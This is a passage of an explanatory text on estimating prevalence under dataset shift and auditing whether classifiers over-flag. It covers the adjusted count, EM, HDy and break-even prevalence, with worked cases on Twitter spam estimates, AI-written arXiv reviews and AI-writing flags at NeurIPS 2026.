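All of these estimators learn from cases with known labels and then make an estimate for a population whose labels nobody knows. The result depends on how the two groups differ. Let P stand for probabilities in the labelled data and Q for probabilities in the audited population. X is what the classifier sees of a case, and Y is its true class. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) defines three kinds of shift, which might look like this in content moderation:

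| Kind of shift | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | P(Y) and Q(Y) may differ, but P(X given Y) = Q(X given Y) | Spammers triple their output using their old templates, and ordinary posts stay the same |
| Covariate shift | P(X) and Q(X) differ, but P(Y given X) = Q(Y given X) | A platform doubles its length limit, so long posts become common, but any particular text is as likely to be abusive as before |
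| Concept shift | P(Y given X) and Q(Y given X) differ, but P(X) = Q(X) | A platform widens its harassment rule to cover mocking nicknames, so posts it used to allow become violations |

The adjusted count assumes prior shift, meaning that the mix of true cases and non-cases changes but the posts within each class keep the same distribution. The classifier's recall and false positive rate then stay the same. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) point out in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* that a weaker condition is enough. The posts can change as long as each class's scores keep the same distribution.

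Even under pure prior shift, the same score corresponds to a different probability. Suppose half the posts in the training data were spam, and a post scores 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where only 1% of posts are spam, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same post then has odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

### Averaging the scores

The simplest score-based estimate is the average score, which researchers call "probabilistic classify and count". It works if the scores are calibrated for the audited population, meaning, for example, that 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are true cases. Prior shift breaks this calibration.

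In the social network example, 0.5% of accounts are fake. Suppose the classifier learned from data in which half the accounts were fake, and gives fakes an average score of 0.9 and genuine accounts an average of 0.1. The average score across the network would be 0.5% × 0.9 + 99.5% × 0.1 = 10.4%, about twenty times the true prevalence.

The fix is the same as for the flag rate. Subtract the average score of non-cases, and divide by the gap between the two averages: (10.4% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 0.5%. Tasche shows in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, 2024) that under prior shift the same relation holds for any quantity that can be computed from a case's features:

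average in the population = π × average among true cases + (1 − π) × average among non-cases

If the quantity is 1 for flagged cases and 0 for all others, this formula gives the flag rate, and solving it for π gives the adjusted count.

### Correcting the scores and the prevalence together

To estimate the new prevalence by averaging the scores, we must first correct them, but the correction depends on that prevalence. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way around this in 2002, using expectation-maximisation (EM). Their method starts with an estimate of the prevalence, uses it to correct the scores, averages them to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

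Let ω be the prevalence in the training data, θ the current guess, and s a case's original score. The corrected score is:

s′ = (θ/ω)s / [(θ/ω)s + ((1 − θ)/(1 − ω))(1 − s)]

Each round corrects the original scores using the latest guess of the prevalence. The average of the corrected scores is the new guess.

Suppose half the training posts were spam, and five new posts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first guess is the training prevalence, which leaves the scores as they are. Their average is 40%, and the next two rounds go as follows:

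| Original score | Corrected with θ = 40% | Corrected with θ = 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Average: 40% | 34% | 31% |

The guesses keep falling and settle at about 27%. If the scores were calibrated on the training data and only prevalence has changed, this is the prevalence that makes the observed scores most likely. Five posts are far too few for a reliable estimate.

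### Solving for several classes at once

Many moderation systems sort posts into more than two classes. Suppose a classifier chooses between spam, harassment and ordinary posts, and labelled data show how it treats each:

| True class | Labelled spam | Labelled harassment | Labelled ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Harassment | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 2% | 4% | 94% |

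If 10% of posts are spam, 5% are harassment and the rest are ordinary, the classifier will label 10.2% as spam and 7.4% as harassment. The spam count is nearly right, but the harassment count is almost 50% too high, mostly because the classifier mislabels ordinary posts as harassment.

Each count gives one equation in the unknown prevalences. The harassment count gives 7.4% = 5% × (spam) + 70% × (harassment) + 4% × (ordinary). Inverting the matrix in the table solves the equations together and recovers the true prevalences of 10% for spam and 5% for harassment. Lipton, Wang and Smola called this method "black-box shift estimation" in 2018 because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Moreo, González and del Coz (2026) note in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* that with two classes it is the same as the adjusted count.

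### Matching whole distributions

Another family of methods compares histograms of scores. HDy, which González-Castro and colleagues introduced, makes one histogram from known true cases and another from known non-cases, then finds the mixture of the two closest to the histogram of the audited population. It measures closeness using the Hellinger distance, which is zero if two histograms are identical and one if they don't overlap.

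With only three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Posts | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | Distance from audited posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spam | 10% | 30% | 60% | |
| Known ordinary posts | 80% | 15% | 5% | |
| Audited posts | 66% | 18% | 16% | |
| Mixture with 10% spam | 73% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 0.06 |
| Mixture with 20% spam | 66% | 18% | 16% | 0 |
| Mixture with 30% spam | 59% | 19.5% | 21.5% | 0.06 |

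HDy would estimate that 20% of the audited posts are spam. A generalisation called DyS allows other measures of distance. A newer method, KDEy, replaces the histograms with smooth curves, which work better with many classes. Matching doesn't require a classifier, and researchers have applied the same idea to word frequencies to estimate how much text AI has written.

### What the experiments found

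In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested six methods for estimating the share of positive reviews among Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained each method on 5,000 reviews, tested it on samples of 500, and varied one kind of shift at a time. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The first column of results averages over rises and falls in prevalence, and the other two show results for methods trained only on electronics reviews and tested only on book reviews.

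| Method | Prevalence changes by about 50 points | Electronics to books, prevalence stays at 50% | Electronics to books, prevalence rises from 50% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 16.7 | 10.7 | 23.1 |
| Adjusted count | 8.8 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Average score | 16.1 | 6.5 | 21.3 |
| Adjusted average score | 3.9 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| DyS | 2.9 | 14.2 | 18.8 |
| EM | 2.7 | 20.0 | 23.6 |

EM was the best method under prior shift and the worst when only the type of product changed. In the second case, it adjusted its estimate as if the unfamiliar scores came from a change in prevalence, which had not happened. The plain average score makes no such adjustment, so it had the smallest error.

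In less extreme cases, where the mix of books and electronics changed only moderately and prevalence changed as well, EM was usually among the best methods, with errors of two or three points. But an auditor rarely knows how much or in what way the population has changed, and González and colleagues say there is no general way to find out reliably.

González and colleagues also simulated concept shift by changing the number of stars at which a review counts as positive. Every method got worse as the definitions diverged. In one test, though, the change made average scores look better, because calling three-star reviews positive partly offset an underestimate of about 15 points. They call this kind of improvement accidental.

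An estimator also applies whatever definition was used to label its training data. If a platform's labellers follow a broader rule than the one the platform announced, EM will estimate how many posts break the broader rule.

LeQua 2024, a public competition whose results Bunse and colleagues published, tested prior shift on a larger scale. Entrants estimated the share of positive reviews in each of 5,000 samples of 250 reviews, with true prevalence ranging from 0 to 100%. KDEy had the lowest average error, at 2.0 points, followed by EM at 2.1. The average error was 2.6 points for the adjusted count, 8.0 for the raw flag rate and 10.2 for the average score. The organisers describe the two-class problem as almost "solved".

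The task was much harder with 28 product categories. The average category contains 3.6% of reviews, and the most accurate entry on this measure was off by 1.3 percentage points per category, compared with 1.7 for raw counts.

Another LeQua task changed both prevalence and the mix of books and electronics, and EM's average error was still only 2.0 points. This seems to contradict the 2023 results, but the organisers think their test was too easy. The language model they used to convert reviews to numbers captured sentiment much better than subject matter, so the classifiers may have barely distinguished books from electronics.

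More recent studies mainly refine these methods. Moreo and colleagues compared six methods on 42 datasets of text, images and tables, with between 2 and 100 classes. Their new version of KDEy had the best average rank for error, 1.9 out of 6, against 2.5 for EM, 4.1 for the adjusted count and 5.7 for average scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports a method that consistently beat EM on two standard image datasets. Both studies test label shift, another name for prior shift, so they don't show how accurate the methods would be if the population of ordinary users changed.

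### How far to trust the intervals

Igiraneza and colleagues tested whether the 90% intervals around such estimates contain the true prevalence 90% of the time. They simulated scores for classifiers of different strengths and tested each on 1,010 samples, with prevalence covering every whole percentage from 0 to 100. They also used real data, including virus sequences that may resist HIV antibodies.

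Their own method, Precise Quantifier, resembles HDy but treats both reference histograms as uncertain. With a reasonably strong classifier, its intervals were the narrowest of the methods tested and still contained the true value often enough. EM's intervals were the second narrowest, and it often had a smaller error than Precise Quantifier on real data.

Intervals were less reliable on the 42 collections used by Moreo and colleagues. They were meant to contain each class's true prevalence 95% of the time. Intervals made by resampling raw counts missed that target by 39 percentage points on average, because resampling accounts for chance but not for bias. A Bayesian version of the adjusted count missed by only 4 points, but its intervals were wide. Bayesian EM missed by 11 points, and the new KDEy by 8, or 3 after tuning on extra labelled data. These tests all used prior shift, which the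 methods are designed for. Coverage could be much worse if the population has changed in some other way.

### Where the estimates go wrong

A classifier's recall can change when the mix of cases within a class changes. Suppose half of a platform's spam is cryptocurrency scams, of which the classifier catches 95%, and half is fake reviews, of which it catches 40%. Its overall recall is 67.5%. If scammers become more active and scams grow to 80% of spam, recall rises to 84%, even though the classifier has not changed.

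If 2% of posts are now spam and the false positive rate is 1%, the platform flags 2.66% of posts. The adjusted count still uses the old recall, so it gives a prevalence of 2.5%. An auditor who accepted this estimate would conclude that at least 6% of flags are false, but the true prevalence implies that at least 25% are. If the hard-to-detect spam had grown instead, the estimate would have been too low.

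González and colleagues tested this by changing only the number of positive book reviews. The adjusted methods got worse, while raw counts and average scores improved slightly. When positive book reviews became scarce, for example, most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics. The classifier missed more of those, which happened to offset its tendency to overestimate.

Badly calibrated scores are a particular problem for EM. In the five-post example, suppose the classifier overstates the odds for every post by a factor of three. The scores become 0.96, 0.82, 0.56, 0.25 and 0.25. The posts are still in the same order, but EM's estimate rises from 27% to 72%.

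Igiraneza and colleagues ran a similar test with distortions that could turn a score of 0.5 into 0.99. Methods that use fixed-width bins, including HDy and DyS, became less accurate, and their intervals contained the true prevalence less often. Nearly all the scores had moved into the top bins, so these methods could no longer distinguish them. The distortion didn't affect Precise Quantifier, which sets its bins so that each holds the same number of labelled cases. EM also stayed accurate, because the team had first recalibrated the scores on labelled data. An auditor should therefore ask an operator when it last recalibrated its scores, and on what data.

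When the target class is rare, small changes among non-cases affect score-based estimates as much as they affect the adjusted count. If the average score of the social network's genuine accounts rose from 0.10 to 0.11, the adjusted average would increase from the correct 0.5% to 1.7%.

Benchmarks provide little evidence about such low prevalences. LeQua drew prevalence evenly from the whole range, so only about one in a hundred of its samples would have had a prevalence below 1%. The organisers found that relative errors were concentrated at both ends of the range. Moreo and colleagues also found extreme prevalences harder to estimate. They improved the results by giving the Bayesian methods a prior that favoured extreme values, but an auditor who does this partly assumes the prevalence they are trying to estimate.

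Finally, the classifier may hardly separate the two classes. If its scores contain no information, a calibrated classifier gives every case a score equal to the training prevalence. The average score and EM's estimate then equal the training prevalence too, because EM starts there and its updates don't change the value. With a useless spam detector trained on data that was half spam, EM would estimate that half of any platform's posts are spam. The adjusted count instead becomes unstable. Among its 100 worst errors, González and colleagues found 46 in which the denominator was below 0.05.

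### When ordinary users start to look like spammers

In the HDy example, the scores of the audited posts exactly matched a mixture with 20% spam. But a different population could produce the same histogram. Suppose only 5% of posts are spam, and small shops have begun to advertise with discount codes and links, as spammers do. If about one in six ordinary posts now gets scores like those of spam, the bins again contain 66%, 18% and 16% of posts.

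The general argument takes one line. Let F₁ be the distribution of scores for true cases and F₀ the original one for non-cases. An estimator that assumes prior shift sees:

πF₁ + (1 − π)F₀

If true prevalence is π*, which is lower than π, the score distribution will be the same as at prevalence π when a share (π − π*)/(1 − π*) of non-cases has begun to score like true cases. If π is 20% and π* is 5%, that share is 15.8%. An estimator that uses only the scores cannot distinguish these two populations, however many posts are in the sample.

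Suppose the platform flags posts with high scores. In the labelled data, that gives a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. In both populations it flags 16% of posts, but the flags have very different meanings:

| | 20% spam, ordinary posts unchanged | 5% spam, ordinary posts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 16% | 16% |
| Correct flags, as a share of all posts | 12% | 3% |
| Precision | 75% | 19% |
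| False positive rate | 5% | 13.7% |
| HDy's estimate of prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Adjusted count | 20% | 20% |

The platform could show that two methods both estimate spam prevalence at 20%, and that it flags fewer posts than that. An auditor who accepted this estimate would find no excess flags. A survey that put prevalence at 5% would indicate that at least 69% of the flags are false.

Sometimes the scores show that something other than prevalence has changed. Suppose there is no spam at all, and ordinary posts have moved mostly into the middle bin, so that the three bins contain 60%, 35% and 5% of posts. No mixture of the old histograms fits these proportions. The adjusted count also gives conflicting estimates, 0% if the platform flags only high scores and 29% if it flags middle scores too. An auditor with access to scores should therefore check how well the best mixture fits and repeat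 the adjusted count at several thresholds. Prior shift is a bad assumption if the fit is poor or the estimates conflict. Even if the fit is good and the estimates agree, ordinary posts may have changed in a way that produces the same scores as more spam would.

This is a realistic danger, because the ordinary posts a classifier wrongly flags are those that resemble its target. If innocent users take up a new fashion that triggers false flags, a score-based prevalence estimate will tend to rise also.

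### A consistency test

An estimate from the audited classifier's own scores can't serve as the independent figure in an overreach audit. The flags and the estimate come from the same scores, so an error that inflates one will often inflate the other. EM and HDy use more detail from the scores than the adjusted count does, but they depend on them just as much. Agreement among these methods mainly reflects the scores and the assumption they share.

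Agreement is still somewhat useful as a check that the operator's figures are consistent with one another, but disagreement can be much more informative. Suppose the social network flags 2% of accounts, but running EM on its own scores gives an estimate that only 0.5% are fake. If that estimate is right, at most a quarter of the flags are correct. The operator can reply that the scores are badly calibrated or that the population has changed, but then it has to explain why anyone should trust flags based on those scores.

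Using a different classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. One LeQua team instead trained a neural network on whole samples of reviews with known prevalence, without using a classifier. The team came first in the 28-category task on the competition's official measure of relative error. Such a system wouldn't depend on the audited classifier's scores, but it would still reflect the definitions and mistakes of whoever measured prevalence in its training samples.

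The best remedy is to label new posts from the audited population. Reviewers who labelled a random sample of 1,000 of the platform's current posts, without seeing the scores, would find about 50 spam posts if prevalence was 5% and about 200 if it was 20%. That difference is large enough to tell the two apart without EM or HDy. The auditor could also use the sample to measure the current false positive rate, which would be close to 14% instead of the 5% in the old labelled data.

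## Running the check when prevalence is disputed

A freshly labelled random sample can decide between prevalence estimates of 5% and 20% only if someone can get the sample and both sides accept the labels. Often neither condition is met, and the auditor has only the two disputed estimates. The two sides may disagree about what counts as a case, how many cases remain undetected, or whether a source has skewed its estimate out of self-interest. Different evidence is relevant to each disagreement.

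Disputes about definitions are the easiest to measure. Reviewers can label one random sample twice, once under each definition. If 1,000 accounts include 10 that impersonate somebody and another 20 that post automatically without impersonating anyone, prevalence is 1% under the narrow definition and 3% under the broad one, and both sides have their facts right. Labelling can't show which definition is better, but an audit of overreach should use the one the operator announced.

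Disputes about hidden cases call for a more thorough search of a random sample. Reviewers who can see phone numbers and login locations may find fakes that look genuine from their public profiles. If nobody can get that access, two separate searches of the same population can help. Suppose one search finds 100 fakes, another finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second search found 40% of the first one's fakes. If it also found 40% of all the other fakes, the total is 200. The most convincing fakes tend to escape both searches, though, so the true total is probably higher.

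A source's stake in the result is a good reason to check its prevalence estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong. The best remedy is for the source to give its sample to someone without a stake to relabel. If that isn't possible, an estimate that goes against the interests of the side that funded it deserves extra weight.

### Break-even prevalence

While the dispute remains open, the auditor can ask how common cases would have to be for the operator's claims to be true. Precision equals rπ/f, so if recall is at most r, a share p of the flags can be right only if:

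π ≥ p·f/r

The right-hand side is the break-even prevalence. The social network in the original example flags 2% of accounts. Half of its flags can be right only if at least 1% of accounts are fake, or 1.25% if recall is 80%. More ambitious claims need more fakes:

| Share of flags that are right | Recall 100% | Recall 80% | Recall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 75% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 3% |
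| 90% | 1.8% | 2.25% | 3.6% |

No prevalence estimate goes into this table, so neither side can object that the auditor picked the wrong one.

The auditor should then report the break-even beside each side's figure. Suppose the network estimates that 2% of accounts are fake, and the outside study's estimate is 0.5%. At 80% recall, the network's figure implies that 80% of its flags are right, and the study's figure implies 20%. The auditor should report that half the flags can be right only if at least 1.25% of accounts are fake, and give both estimates. The average of the two estimates is also 1.25%, but neither side's evidence supports using it to conclude that half the flags are right. Averaging makes sense for two noisy measurements of the same quantity, but disputed figures usually measure different things.

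### AI-written reviews on arXiv

On 31 October 2025 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, tightened its practice for computer science by requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission (*Attention Authors*, 2025). HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv as saying that submissions had risen in all its categories, and that the rise was "particularly pronounced" in computer science.

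According to *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, arXiv justified the rule by citing a growing amount of AI-generated content in reviews, but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak tried to supply them. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews and non-reviews, counting position papers as reviews, then ran two detectors on the titles and abstracts.

The first detector, called Alpha, is a word-frequency estimator. It gives no verdict on any particular abstract. It starts from two reference collections, one human-written and one AI-written, and compares how often adjectives appear in each. It then treats the new abstracts as a mixture of the two, with an unknown AI share α:

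expected frequency of a word = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

Suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI ones. If 3% of new abstracts contain it, the estimated share written by AI, α, is (3% − 1%)/(11% − 1%) = 20%. This is the same calculation as the adjusted count, with the word's presence replacing the classifier's flag. The Alpha method uses many adjectives at once and estimates α as the value that makes the observed words most likely.

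The second detector, Pangram, is a commercial classifier that judges each abstract separately. Elazar and Antoniak counted an abstract as AI-generated even if Pangram rated it only "possibly AI". Both detectors gave reviews the higher share, but their figures for reviews are far apart:

| Computer science papers | Alpha, 2025 (corrected) | Pangram, 2025 | Alpha's false positives, 2020–2022 | Pangram's false positives, 2020–2022 |
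|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 28.2% | 43.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Other papers | 18.9% | 23.3% | 1.9% | 0% |

Alpha's 13.1% flag rate comes from papers that almost all predate ChatGPT, so nearly all of those flags must be errors. The 28.2% estimate for reviews is already corrected for them. Undoing the correction gives raw flag rates of about 37.6% for reviews and 20.4% for other papers, so the correction shrinks the gap between them from 17 percentage points to 9. The remaining gap assumes that the old error rate still holds. If Alpha's false positive rate on reviews had risen from 13% to 23% by 2025, there would be no gap.

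Estimates could plausibly drift in either direction, because people read about AI vocabulary and react to it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that well-known AI-style words became less frequent in arXiv abstracts from April 2024. The paper attributes this to researchers noticing the words in spring 2024 and quickly editing them out. An estimator that still relied on those words would miss some AI text. If authors instead picked up AI habits in their own writing, it would overestimate the amount of AI text.

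Pangram's 43.3% figure for 2025 probably comes from fewer than 100 reviews, because Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on only 100 computer science papers a month and about 8% of papers are reviews. That gives a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The paper also gives a lower estimate, that 4,783 of 12,133 reviews (39.4%) were AI-generated.

More importantly, a paper with an AI-written abstract may not itself be AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 papers from 2023 to 2025 whose abstracts it had flagged. It flagged only 33 of the 65 reviews and 216 of the 365 other papers. Adjusting for this lowers the 2025 estimates to about 26% of reviews and 16% of other papers. The adjusted estimates omit papers with a human-written abstract and an AI-written body, though these are presumably less common.

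There are three figures for reviews. Alpha estimates how much AI-generated or AI-modified text a whole group of abstracts contains. Pangram's 43.3% is the share of abstracts that looked AI-written when checked individually, and the 26% is the share of papers whose full text also looked AI-written. None of these figures separates papers that a model invented from papers whose authors had a model polish the English. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, and a better detector would not resolve that part.

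Suppose a journal's detector flags half of all computer science reviews from 2025, and its vendor claims that 90% of the flags are right. Even with perfect recall, the break-even prevalence is 45%, which is above all three figures but within Pangram's margin of error. The vendor's claim is therefore doubtful. If the journal wants only half the flags to be right, the break-even prevalence is 25%, just below the lowest figure, so this weaker claim could be true if recall is close to perfect. If the detector is Pangram itself, the auditor should leave out both Pangram figures because they aren't independent of it.

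Another word-frequency method gives only a lower limit. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) compared the share of 2024 abstracts containing certain words with the share expected from 2021–22 data. For one word the excess was 4.5 percentage points, which suggests that a language model had processed at least 4.5% of abstracts. Counting abstracts with at least one word from a group of rarer style words raised the excess to 11.1 points, and doing the same with a group of common ones raised it to 11.0. The true share could be much higher, because a processed abstract that contains none of these words adds nothing to the excess.

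Even a lower limit on prevalence can be enough to answer a charge that a classifier flags too much. If a detector flags 12% of those abstracts and its maker claims 90% precision, the break-even prevalence at perfect recall is 10.8%. A lower limit at or above that figure shows that the claim is possible.

### What arXiv's claim needed

Both detectors support the claim that reviews are more likely than other papers to contain AI text. But a rule meant to reduce moderators' work also needs evidence about how many such reviews and other papers there are. In 2025, authors posted about 12,000 computer science reviews and 142,000 other papers. Alpha's rates imply that 3,420 of the reviews and 26,736 of the other papers were AI-generated.

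We can treat the rule as a crude classifier that flags a paper as AI-generated if it is a review. Its flag rate would be 7.9%, against a prevalence of 19.6% by Alpha's estimate. There is no excess of flags, yet only 28% of them would be right, and the rule would catch only 11% of the AI-generated papers. (In practice it also spares reviews that have already passed peer review.)

Elazar and Antoniak conclude that banning reviews makes little sense as a way to save moderators time. I think "unproven" would be fairer, because their data cover only the papers arXiv posted, while moderators handle every paper submitted.

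If moderators rejected thousands of AI-written reviews, the posted papers wouldn't show it. Elazar and Antoniak asked for submission data but didn't get it. To settle the matter, arXiv would have to publish how many submitted reviews and other papers were AI-written, and how much moderator time each kind took.

### Twitter's 5%

The argument over spam on Twitter involved all three kinds of dispute. Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy the company for $44 billion, then tried to cancel the deal in July. In its annual report for 2021, Twitter had estimated that false or spam accounts were "fewer than 5%" of its monetizable daily active users, which are accounts that log in on a given day through a service that can show ads. It had 217 million of these in the last quarter of 2021, so the estimate allowed for up to about 11 million false or spam accounts. Twitter also warned in the report that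 the real number could be higher.

Twitter (2022) explained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission how it arrived at the figure. Every quarter, several trained reviewers separately judged each of thousands of randomly chosen daily users against the company's spam rules, using private as well as public data. In its court reply to Musk, reproduced in *Twitter v. Musk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022), Twitter put the sample at about 100 accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter.

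The sample was large enough, although Musk's side called 100 accounts a day meager. Over 90 days, that comes to 9,000 accounts, and at a prevalence of 5%, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. If the true share had been 10%, reviewers who judged correctly would have found about 900 spam accounts instead of 450. Only errors in judging the accounts or a sample that wasn't random could have hidden a difference that large.

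The opposing estimate came from an automated tool. In the Musk Parties' *Defendants’ Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff’s Verified Complaint* (2022), Musk's lawyers said that one-third of "visible" accounts, those that publicly tweet, retweet or like, might be false or spam. Visible accounts made up about 30% of daily users, so about 10% of daily users would be false or spam even if all the silent accounts were genuine, a figure the lawyers called a conservative floor.

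The 10% is a floor only if the tool wrongly flagged few accounts, because the one-third figure counts every flagged account, whether or not it was a bot. If Twitter's estimate was right, fewer than half of the flags behind the 10% were correct. Twitter replied that the tool, Botometer, used different standards from its own and had rated Musk's own account a likely bot. It also objected that the data included many accounts that weren't daily users and left out most daily users.

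Musk's hired analysts didn't agree with one another either. Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022) reports that two of them had estimated 5.3% and 11% in early July. Duffy and Fung's *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter* attributes the 11% to Cyabra, an Israeli firm that had earlier estimated 13.7% from public data. SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter’s Many Fake Accounts* adds a range from a third firm, CounterAction. The share was disputed again in 2026, when shareholders took Musk to trial over tweets about the deal. Twitter's former finance chief, Ned Segal, testified that it was closer to 1%, according to Newswav's *Closing arguments set to begin in Twitter shareholder trial*. KIRO 7 reports that Musk put it at 20% or more.

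| Source of the estimate | Spam share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Segal, at the 2026 trial | about 1% | probably daily users |
| Twitter's annual report | under 5% | daily users |
| An analyst working for Musk | 5.3% | the user base |
| Musk's counterclaims | at least 10% | daily users |
| CounterAction, for Musk | 10–14.2% | accounts of value to advertisers |
| Cyabra, for Musk | 11% | all users |
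| Cyabra, before Musk hired it | 13.7% | all accounts |
| Musk, at the 2026 trial | at least 20% | not stated |

The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. Twitter counted violations of its own spam rules, which permit automated accounts that post weather reports or earthquake alerts. A program that looks for unusual behaviour may flag those accounts, along with some people. Cyabra's chief executive told Duffy and Fung that its algorithms would probably flag his grandmother as suspicious because she posts at odd hours and jumps between topics.

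The two sides also had different data. Twitter's reviewers had phone numbers and IP addresses, which can expose a spammer whose posts look ordinary. Musk's analysts had a stream of public activity, so they couldn't see accounts used only for reading. Cyabra said it couldn't estimate the share of daily users.

Both sides had an interest in the figure, since Musk wanted to leave or renegotiate the deal and Twitter sold advertising based on its user numbers. The counterclaims also allege that Twitter tied executive bonuses to the daily user count, an allegation Twitter dismissed as irrelevant. The 5.3% is probably the most informative outside figure, because Musk's side paid for it and it barely exceeds Twitter's limit. But the 11% also came from Musk's side, so the 5.3% doesn't vindicate Twitter. Filippo Menczer, a bot researcher whom Twitter had consulted, told the Associated Press that precise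 counts are "almost impossible" and guessed that the true figure lay between the two sides' claims.

Independent reviewers could have settled most of this dispute by relabelling one of Twitter's quarterly samples using its private data. That never happened in public, because Musk completed the purchase before the case reached trial. The later shareholder case concerned what Musk had told investors, so a final ruling won't establish how many accounts were spam. Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the jury's fraud verdict for one of two tweets. The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026) reports that Musk appealed in November 2026.

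### Base rates that depend on the flags

Even if the 5% figure had been exactly right, it would have been unsuitable for auditing Twitter's own spam filter, because it covered only spam that got past the filter. Twitter said it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day, during or soon after their creation, and it stopped counting an account as a daily user once it had identified the account as spam. Pinterest's estimate is similarly limited to content that somebody viewed. Comparing the 5% with some 90 million removals a quarter would make correct removals look wrong.

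In that case the classifier lowers the measured base rate. A classifier can also raise official counts when the cases it detects are added to them. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 500 are fraudulent, and learns of 100 of those from tips. Its official fraud rate is 0.1%. It then installs a classifier that flags 2,000 claims, including 400 of the fraudulent ones. If investigators judge every flag correctly and tips reveal 20 more cases, the official count rises from 100 to 420. Fraud appears to have more than quadrupled, although the actual number of fraudulent claims is still 500.

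The effect is worse if the investigators are careless. Suppose they record fraud whenever a customer doesn't answer their letters, and 640 of the 1,600 honest customers don't answer. The official count is now 1,060, or 1.06% of claims. Half the insurer's flags can be right only if prevalence is at least 1%, and the insurer can cite its own statistics as evidence that it is. But the true prevalence is still 0.5%, and only 20% of the flags are right. If the insurer uses the new figure to justify a lower threshold, the next year's count will probably be even higher.

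An auditor can look for this by asking how each recorded case first came to the insurer's attention. If most of the growth comes from flagged claims, the count can't serve as a base rate for those flags. The auditor can also compare branches that use the classifier with branches that don't, or check whether the official rate jumps whenever the insurer changes the threshold.

### When the range is too wide

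Estimates of Twitter spam range from 1% to 20%, so the comparison cannot settle whether a classifier that flags 2% of daily users is flagging too many. If Segal's 1% is right, at least half of the flags are wrong, but at 5% or 20% they could all be right. The auditor can report only the break-even prevalence of 2%, below which some flags must be wrong.

If a classifier flagged 30% of daily users, at least a third of its flags would be wrong even at a prevalence of 20%. The check depends on whether the highest defensible prevalence is below p·f/r, not on how wide the range of estimates is. Prevalence estimates of 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of 100, but that disagreement doesn't help an operator that flags 5% of cases, because at least 80% of those flags are wrong under either estimate.

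This gives an operator a reason to promote a high estimate, however poor. The auditor can guard against this by deciding which estimates to admit before looking at the flag rate, and by admitting only those with a stated definition, population and method. Musk's 20% would fail because it has no stated population, and the 10% floor would fail because it is an uncorrected flag rate. An auditor who chooses after seeing the flag rate can get almost any answer by dropping inconvenient figures.

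The break-even can still reveal when an operator's flag volume contradicts its own prevalence estimate, no matter how widely other estimates vary. If Twitter had flagged 10% of its daily users as spam while telling investors that fewer than 5% were, its own estimate would have implied that more than half of those flags were wrong.

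## A worked audit: AI-writing flags at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. For 2026, the track's chairs required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". The chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, the commercial detector that Elazar and Antoniak used on arXiv abstracts. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 273 of 969 submissions, or 28.2%, had received Pangram's highest possible score. The chairs would reject 178 papers without review and request evidence that another 123 had complied with the rule.

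Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if this probability exceeds 75%, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, though people may still have written some of the text.

The chairs called the 28.2% surprisingly high, partly because Pangram had rated only 1% of papers as AI-generated at ICLR, another large AI conference. An auditor who suspected that Pangram was flagging too many papers could start from the same mismatch. Here the unit is the paper, a flag is a score of 100%, and f, the share of papers flagged, is 28.2%.

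### Three comparison rates

If prevalence at the position paper track were the same as the rate Pangram found elsewhere, most of the 273 flags would have to be false:

| Where the comparison rate comes from | Papers | Rate | Real cases expected among 969 | Minimum share of flags that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | about 19,500 | 1% | 10 | 96% |
| NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 2.1% | 20 | 93% |
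| NeurIPS position paper track, 2025 | 536 | 8.2% | 79 | 71% |

The subtraction is correct, but all three rates are Pangram's own flag rates on other collections of papers, so none is an independent prevalence estimate.

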